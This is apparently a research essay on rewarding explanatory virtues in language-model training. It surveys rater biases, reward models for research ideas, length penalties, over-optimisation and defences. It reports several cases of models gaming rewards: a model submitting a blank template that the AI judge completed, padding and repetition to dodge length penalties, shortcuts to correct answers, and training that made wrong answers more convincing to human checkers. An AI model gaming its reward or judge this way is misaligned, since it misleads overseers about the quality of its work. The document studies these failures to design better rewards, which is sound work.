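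Studies of everyday explanations seem to support this. When 235 people rated answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum on Reddit, they gave higher ratings to answers with more independent causes (a correlation of 0.64) and to longer answers (0.60). Whether they found the evidence credible made no significant difference. In a follow-up, 90 people read explanations for events such as China's continued population growth under its one-child policy. Some versions combined two separate explanations, and each of these scored at least as high as either explanation alone. One of the explanations for China's growth relied on a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly.

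These results may arise because people reading a finished explanation tend to assume its causes are real and want enough of them to make the event seem inevitable. In the alien experiments, by contrast, participants had to decide which causes were present. Raters judging a model's answers usually read finished explanations too, so they may reward extra causes without asking whether each one is true.

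Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation seem better. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues reported that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings made them more satisfying to non-experts, especially when the explanations were bad. It did not make them more satisfying to experts.

### From ratings to rewards

Training can turn a modest preference among raters into a nearly constant one in the model. Suppose one explanation is twice as probable as another but less simple, and 67% of raters prefer the simpler one. A reward model that matches their preferences will score the simpler explanation higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.69) is about 67%.

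If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the main model's earlier behaviour, ideal training multiplies the model's odds of giving the simpler explanation by e^(0.69/β), or about 1,000 when β is 0.1. A model that initially gave the two explanations equally often would then give the simpler, less probable one about 99.9% of the time, even though a third of the raters had chosen the better explanation.

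Length is a well-known example of a preference that training exaggerates. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement from training with reward models came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Yin and colleagues therefore adjusted for length when they compared open-ended replies. Length is easy to adjust for because anyone can count words, but it is much harder to measure how far an explanation's appeal exceeds its merits.

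People also tend to become more confident in a claim once somebody explains it, as Tešić and Hahn note in reviewing earlier research. Lombrozo's 2007 paper describes an example from Tversky and Kahneman. People thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with the Soviet Union than that the United States would break off relations at all. The first outcome is a special case of the second, so it can't be more probable, but it includes a reason for the break.

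Training models on human approval can make them more convincing without making them more accurate. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The models got no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to give consistent arguments for false answers. Some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests that people tried.

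The models were small, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But the false arguments were consistent, so a judge who rewarded consistency would have made the problem worse.

### Reward models for research ideas

By 2026, language models could propose research ideas far faster than anyone could test them. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, examined whether reward models can pick out the good ones. Each idea in their benchmark has a title, a question, a motivation, a method and a plan for experiments. They took most of the ideas from machine-learning papers and used three sources of evidence about which of two ideas was better:

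- Peer review: a conference accepted one paper and rejected the other, and reviewers' average scores differed by at least 0.5.
- Citations: one paper received citations at least twice as fast as a similar paper from the same period.
- Expert judgment: two experts compared 100 pairs of ideas, half of which matched a person's idea against an AI's.

The table shows how often different evaluators chose the better idea. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

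| Evaluator | Peer review (%) | Citations (%) | Experts: person's idea against AI's (%) | Experts: two AI ideas (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight general reward models | 48–52 | 44–51 | 8–41 | 43–78 |
| SciJudge, trained on citations | 51.6 | 60.6 | 20 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 58.0 | 58.8 | 79 | 82 |
| IdeaReward (Qwen version) | 67.8 | 72.4 | 98 | 94 |

General reward models, which developers use to score ordinary replies, did no better than guessing when tested against peer review and citations. When a person's idea was compared with an AI's, the models usually gave the higher score to the one experts had rejected. Xin and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards text written by language models. Training a model on such a reward would probably reinforce that style of writing without improving the ideas.

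Xin and colleagues trained IdeaReward, a pair of reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, on 19,670 pairs of ideas. It outperformed all 23 other evaluators they tested on the full benchmark, including much larger models. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn more about research than it would from general ratings. But some of the training pairs matched a human idea against an AI idea, so its 98% score may partly reflect recognising AI writing. Xin and colleagues report that simple shortcuts don't explain its overall performance.

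SciJudge shows that a reward model can closely reflect its source of ratings. Because it was trained on citations, it predicted them better than the other earlier evaluators did, but it performed close to chance on peer review. IdeaReward learned from several sources, which also consist mostly of people's reactions to research. Citations partly reflect whether a method works, but also how fashionable its subject is. Reviewers and readers had also seen the finished papers, while the evaluators were given only the ideas. In a check of 200 examples, people comparing the ideas alone agreed with the paper-based ranking 84.5% of the time.

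Xin and colleagues also tested whether four other evaluators could recognise previously published ideas. The evaluators rated between 42% and 100% of the 50 ideas as novel. One evaluator, Intern-Atlas, found the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still rated every one of them novel, so having the relevant evidence evidently doesn't ensure that a judge will use it.

In a more practical test, IdeaReward picked the best of seven AI-generated ideas on each of 60 topics. Experts preferred its choice over GPT-5.5's in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody carried out the chosen ideas, so the test shows only which ones experts liked.

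### Forecasting which idea will win

A reward can instead depend on how well ideas worked when researchers tried them. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks. A model reads a research goal and two methods, without their results, and predicts which method scored higher on the benchmark. The label doesn't depend on whether a method sounds elegant, novel or exciting.

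The model sees each pair twice, once in each order, and has to choose the better idea both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so the scores are not comparable with IdeaReward's. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20–25% before training and 77.1% after learning to imitate the correct labels. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, scored 61.1% without this training.

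Part of that success may come from recognising which ideas are in fashion. On the easiest pairs, nearly all the trained models did better when the more recent idea had won, although the descriptions gave no dates. Newer methods are often better, so recency can be a useful clue, but it would fail for a good idea in an old style. Rewording the winning idea made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't relying on particular phrases.

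Mule and colleagues also tested 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, using recent papers to reduce the chance that a model already knew the results. The model that had scored 77.1% scored 45.7% on these pairs, about the same as GPT-5. The two results in some pairs were very close, which probably made this set harder, but the drop suggests that much of what the model had learned was specific to language tasks. On 1,750 pairs from another research team, the best version scored 67.5%. Philosophy is much further from such a model's training data than these test sets are.

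The experiment also shows that rewarding correct predictions doesn't ensure good reasoning. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions that wrote out their reasoning before predicting. The reward was 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, with a small adjustment for using the right format. One version stopped giving reasoning partway through training. When the researchers penalised answers shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Another gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent", although it had no information about dates. Both versions predicted correctly more than 70% of the time.

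A third version, which had first imitated explanations extracted from papers, kept giving coherent reasons and was about as accurate. But its reward didn't depend on whether those reasons were good or had led to the prediction. Rewarding the reasoning too would require people to judge it, which would bring back the preferences that a reward for outcomes avoids.

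## How a system can score well on a virtue without explaining anything

A reward for explanatory virtues would take a model's reasons into account, unlike a reward for correct predictions alone. But every virtue has imitations that are easier to produce than a good explanation, and training pushes a model towards whatever earns the reward most easily.

### Everything is F

*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) shows how any theory can be reduced to one short axiom. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the system of truths that best balances simplicity and strength (how informative the system is about the world). But for any system S, however complicated, we can introduce a new basic predicate F that applies to everything in any world where S is true and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" is then true exactly when S is. Since one short axiom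 can now be as strong as we like, simplicity no longer limits strength. The best system would therefore include every truth, and even coincidental regularities would count as laws.

The student with the falling balls could use the same trick. Suppose the patched law takes 150 bits to state and "everything is F" takes 10. If the reward measures only the length of the final statement, the second version scores better, although it makes the same claim. If the reward also counts the 150-bit definition of F, the second version takes 160 bits and scores worse.

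DreamCoder's objective counts definitions in this way. The Neural Theorizer's penalty on steps didn't count its vocabulary, and CompressARC's loss didn't count its parameters. In both systems, some of the complexity seems to have moved into these uncounted parts.

Lewis's remedy is to require every basic term in the axioms to name a "perfectly natural" property, the kind that physics discovers. Plate (2016), in *Logically Simple Properties and Relations*, points out that Lewis never properly defined these properties, and suggests instead using logically simple ones, roughly those that we can't analyse into others. A program that scored theories couldn't recognise either kind of property from the text. A developer would have to fix the list of basic terms in advance, which would prevent the model from inventing F but leave the developer to choose between "green" and "grue".

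Lewis also considered requiring a theory's consequences to be deducible in a specified system of logic, but thought this unnecessary and probably not enough by itself. A similar requirement is more useful for machines. If a program has to calculate from the theory how far a ball falls in two seconds, it can't use "everything is F" until someone defines F.

### Short answers

A short answer can contain a complicated theory. "A spirit, a draught and a magnet pulled the ball down" takes one line but posits three causes. Deriving both the ball's fall and the moon's orbit from one law of gravity could take pages. A penalty on response length favours the first answer.

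Developers usually penalise length to save computation, but their experiments also show how the penalty affects reasoning. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on competition maths. The table gives averages over four sets of problems. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill: correct (%) | Tokens per answer | DeepScaleR: correct (%) | Tokens per answer |
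| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 65.0 | 6,612 | 72.5 | 4,522 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 68.1 | 6,061 | 72.5 | 4,182 |
| Plain length penalty added | 64.6 | 4,747 | 68.3 | 2,981 |
| Limit of about 4,000 tokens in training | 66.7 | 4,590 | 72.1 | 3,824 |
| Length compared only among correct answers | 68.5 | 4,908 | 72.2 | 3,095 |

The plain penalty did the most damage on the easiest problems, where DeepScaleR's answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%.

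Peng and colleagues blame part of the damage on how the training algorithm compares answers. It gives a correct answer a reward of 1 minus a small penalty per token, gives a wrong answer 0, and subtracts the group's average reward from each. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, each takes 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Each correct answer earns 0.6 and the average is 0.15, so its advantage is 0.45 instead of the 0.75 it would have without the penalty. That reduction equals the penalty for 3,000 excess tokens, although no correct answer was shorter. The version with the plain penalty also used a slightly different algorithm from the version without one, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

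Charging wrong answers for their length creates another problem. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, studied the reward

correct − (length / maximum length),

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If a model expects a 50% chance of success after using 60% of the maximum length, trying earns −0.1 on average, while giving up at once earns about 0. One might therefore expect ever shorter answers. In fact, a 4-billion-parameter model's answers became shorter at first without losing accuracy, but then grew longer again, mainly because its wrong answers did. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, leaving more and more incoherent responses. When they rewarded length instead, the later increases came with more repetition.

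Shorter reasoning doesn't always hurt. On questions that a model originally got right 25–50% of the time, He and colleagues found that accuracy often improved as answers became shorter, because extra steps had sometimes led the model away from a correct solution. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a length penalty that is weaker on hard problems improved accuracy on those problems and left it almost unchanged on simple and medium ones. However, the paper compared the trained model with the original, so the improvement could have come from the training rather than the penalty.

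None of these rewards is based on the number of assumptions. They mostly shorten the part of an answer that connects a theory to the facts.

### Vague principles and cautious claims

A model rewarded for unification could score well with a principle such as "everything moves according to its nature". This covers iron balls, planets and smoke, but like Kitcher's "X, therefore X", it would account for any facts, so it rules none out.

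MacKay's argument against flexible theories implies that a principle that allows every possible reading can't make any of them very probable. But a judge who reads the principle in ordinary prose sees no probabilities and may be impressed by how much it covers.

The easiest way to avoid contradictions is to say less. If any two claims in a theory have a 2% chance of contradicting each other, ten claims form 45 pairs and contain 0.9 contradictions on average, while three claims form three pairs and contain 0.06. A reward that subtracts a point for each contradiction therefore favours smaller theories, and an empty answer loses no points at all. Hedging also avoids contradictions, since "the ball may fall about 20 metres, but other distances are possible" is compatible with almost anything. Shafayat and colleagues' model was rewarded for agreeing with itself, and it ended up giving the same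 final answer to almost every question.

### A model that let the judge do the work

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Each prompt was a research question taken from a published machine-learning paper, and an AI judge decided whether the model's idea matched the paper's. A match earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The judge had to interpret prose, as a judge of unification or coherence would, although matching a paper isn't itself an explanatory virtue.

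Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions, and the model found ways to exploit many of them. It wrote ideas that were extremely long, full of irrelevant detail, or too generic to be useful. In one run it stopped proposing ideas and submitted a blank template with words like "your answer here". The judge, which could see the paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning about the answer, compared its own idea with the abstract and found a match. The average reward stayed near 0 for about six passes through the training data and had reached almost 1 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the exploit by reading answers that had earned the full reward.

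They then compared several judges on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. In the table, precision is the share of rewarded ideas that the experts accepted as matches, and recall is the share of accepted ideas that the judge rewarded.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical measure of how similar the texts are | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Overlap in technical terms | 0.79 | 0.23 |
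| One AI judge | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| AI judge imitating peer review | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two AI analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In the last system, two analysts break the ideas into their components and challenge each other's conclusions, and the evaluator decides after reading the debate. The system misses 70% of the good ideas. Salimi and colleagues accept this because missing a good idea only slows the model's learning, whereas wrongly rewarding an idea teaches the model a trick for earning reward without a good idea.

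The judge's perfect precision is based on few cases. Its reported accuracy of 78% implies that about 56 of the 177 ideas were good and that it rewarded only about 17 of them. A judge whose rewards were wrong 16% of the time would still get 17 in a row right about one time in twenty. Salimi and colleagues had also refined the judge using the same 177 ideas, and training will push a model to search for tricks that aren't among them.

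Experts later scored ideas for 30 open research questions. The trained model averaged 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, up from 2.83 before training, and 3.38 for effectiveness, up from 2.93. Its feasibility score fell slightly, from 3.29 to 3.13. But the trained model chose its best idea out of ten for each question, and the untrained model apparently didn't, so selection may explain part of the gains in novelty and effectiveness.

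### Over-optimising a reward model

The blank template is an extreme example of over-optimisation, in which pushing a proxy reward higher eventually lowers the quality it is meant to measure. This can happen without training. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write N answers to each school maths problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. As N increased, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

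To see why accuracy rises and then falls, suppose one answer in 200 is wrong but has an odd feature that makes the reward model score it above all normal answers. A sample of four answers has only a 2% chance of including one of these, so choosing the highest-scoring answer usually helps. In a sample of 512, the chance is 92%, so the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong. Training has a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring answers more common in every round.

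Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising unusual answers. They trained a second network on typical answers to predict part of the reward model's internal state, then subtracted its prediction error from the reward. The error is large for unusual answers. With this penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1% on the school problems and 11.0% on the harder tasks. Using the reward model lowered accuracy on the harder tasks, since choosing the most typical answer without it gave 22.1%.

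A penalty on unusual answers suits school maths, where good solutions look much alike. It would be risky in a search for new theories, because an original theory is also unusual.

### Right answers by illegitimate routes

Models can game accuracy too. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that reach the correct answer but replace the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula, extending a pattern from a few cases, or trying numbers until one fits. Three AI models voted on whether each solution did this. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

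The table covers five of the eleven models tested on the two harder groups.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers reached by a shortcut (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 |

These figures are rough. On about 300 expert-labelled solutions, the voting models missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But at those error rates, the method would overcount shortcuts wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions really used one.

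Some of the shortcuts are also good ways to find the truth. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. A model took the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model avoided the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so the answer had to be correct. The solution deserves its reward if developers want right answers, but it may not if they want the model to learn number theory that it can use elsewhere.

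When Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and legitimately derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. The models declined 22.5% of the problems, including some they could have solved properly.

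The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show that rewarding accuracy taught them to take shortcuts. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts than older ones, as did Claude Opus until version 4.8. Shortcuts seem to depend on answers that are easy to guess and check. The shortcut rate was 42% on the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on a physics benchmark. A model that forecasts next year's measurements can't test its guesses against the question, so forecasting should be harder to game this way.

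### Which defences stop which exploits

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed language, with definitions counted | One-word theories | Vague principles, hedging, a badly chosen language |
| Predictions for new cases, scored by the probability given to the result | Lookup tables, vague principles, hedging | Shortcuts to the right answer |
| A virtue used only to break ties between correct answers | Short wrong answers, silence | Anything that fools the check on correctness |
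| A size limit | Padding | Short empty answers, one-word theories |
| A judge not used in training | Tricks that work only on the training judge | Tricks that work on both judges |

Tests on new cases stop the most exploits. After Helff and colleagues renamed the trains, for example, listing them by name no longer earned a reward. But virtue rewards are most useful where there are no such tests.

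Using a virtue only to break ties limits the harm it can do, since a simple wrong answer can't beat a complicated right one. The method in the last row of Peng and colleagues' table comes close to this. It compares a correct answer's length only with other correct answers, and gives length less weight when few answers are correct. It shortened DeepScaleR's average answer by about a third and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the plain penalty. Where nobody can check correctness, a developer could use the virtue to break ties between theories that fit the known facts equally well. "Everything is F" would win those ties unless the language for stating theories were also fixed.

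A size limit gives a model no reason to write less than the limit allows, so it puts less pressure on the model to shorten its working. DeepScaleR lost only 0.4 points under the 4,000-token limit, although it also saved fewer tokens. The limit has to leave room for the true theory, whose length nobody knows in advance.

An independent judge can reveal that a model has learned to score well with its training judge, but only if the two judges have different weaknesses. Salimi and colleagues used a separate AI model to evaluate the finished system. On questions from one conference, this judge rated three of four other idea-generating systems more novel than the untrained model. The experts, who saw different questions, rated all four less novel than the untrained model. A second AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for people. Developers also have to keep the independent judge out of training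 decisions, because if they adjust a model until that judge approves, its approval becomes another proxy reward.

### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network works by examining its parameters. Its researchers also have to choose between rival explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes an Explanatory Virtues Framework for this. The paper defines an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, and an explanatory value as a property that scientists merely prize. In these terms, each exploit above satisfies an explanatory value that no longer indicates truth.

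The framework gives formulas for many of the virtues, but some of them are easy to satisfy. For example, it counts an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit would raise

log(probability of the data) − complexity.

A clause that explains nothing fails this test, because deleting it raises the score. But replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither term of the score, so the myth about winter could pass unless edits that leave the score unchanged also count against it. The student's frozen curve could pass too, since changing any of its numbers worsens the fit.

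Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take many of the explanatory virtues into account. These proofs turn an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its performance, and a shorter proof counts as a simpler one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. They then used this explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, assuming the worst case for any behavior the explanation didn't cover.

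| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 |
| Split the network into three parts and test each one | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| Prove nothing | 0 | 0 |

The first proof is like a lookup table, exact but very long. The second is about four million times shorter and loses fewer than 5 percentage points. A vague, hedged or one-word explanation would not help calculate a guarantee, so it would score no higher than the last row. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the program's check of the proof.

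A badly designed reward could still give the empty proof the highest score. If a developer writes the guarantee as a fraction and subtracts 0.05 for every doubling of the number of operations, the three real proofs score −1.35, −0.30 and −0.35, while the empty proof scores 0. If the developer subtracts 0.02 instead, the second proof scores highest, at 0.45. Requiring a minimum guarantee and then choosing the shortest proof that meets it would avoid the problem.

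The method also penalises true explanations that leave out small details. The networks were right 99.9% of the time, but the full explanation guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy, because Gross and colleagues couldn't explain some small irregularities in the parameters and had to assume these combined in the worst possible way. Such errors accumulate from one part of a network to the next, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. Compact proofs also require a complete mathematical description of what they explain. Researchers have one for a neural network, because they can read every parameter, but not for an economy or a moral question.
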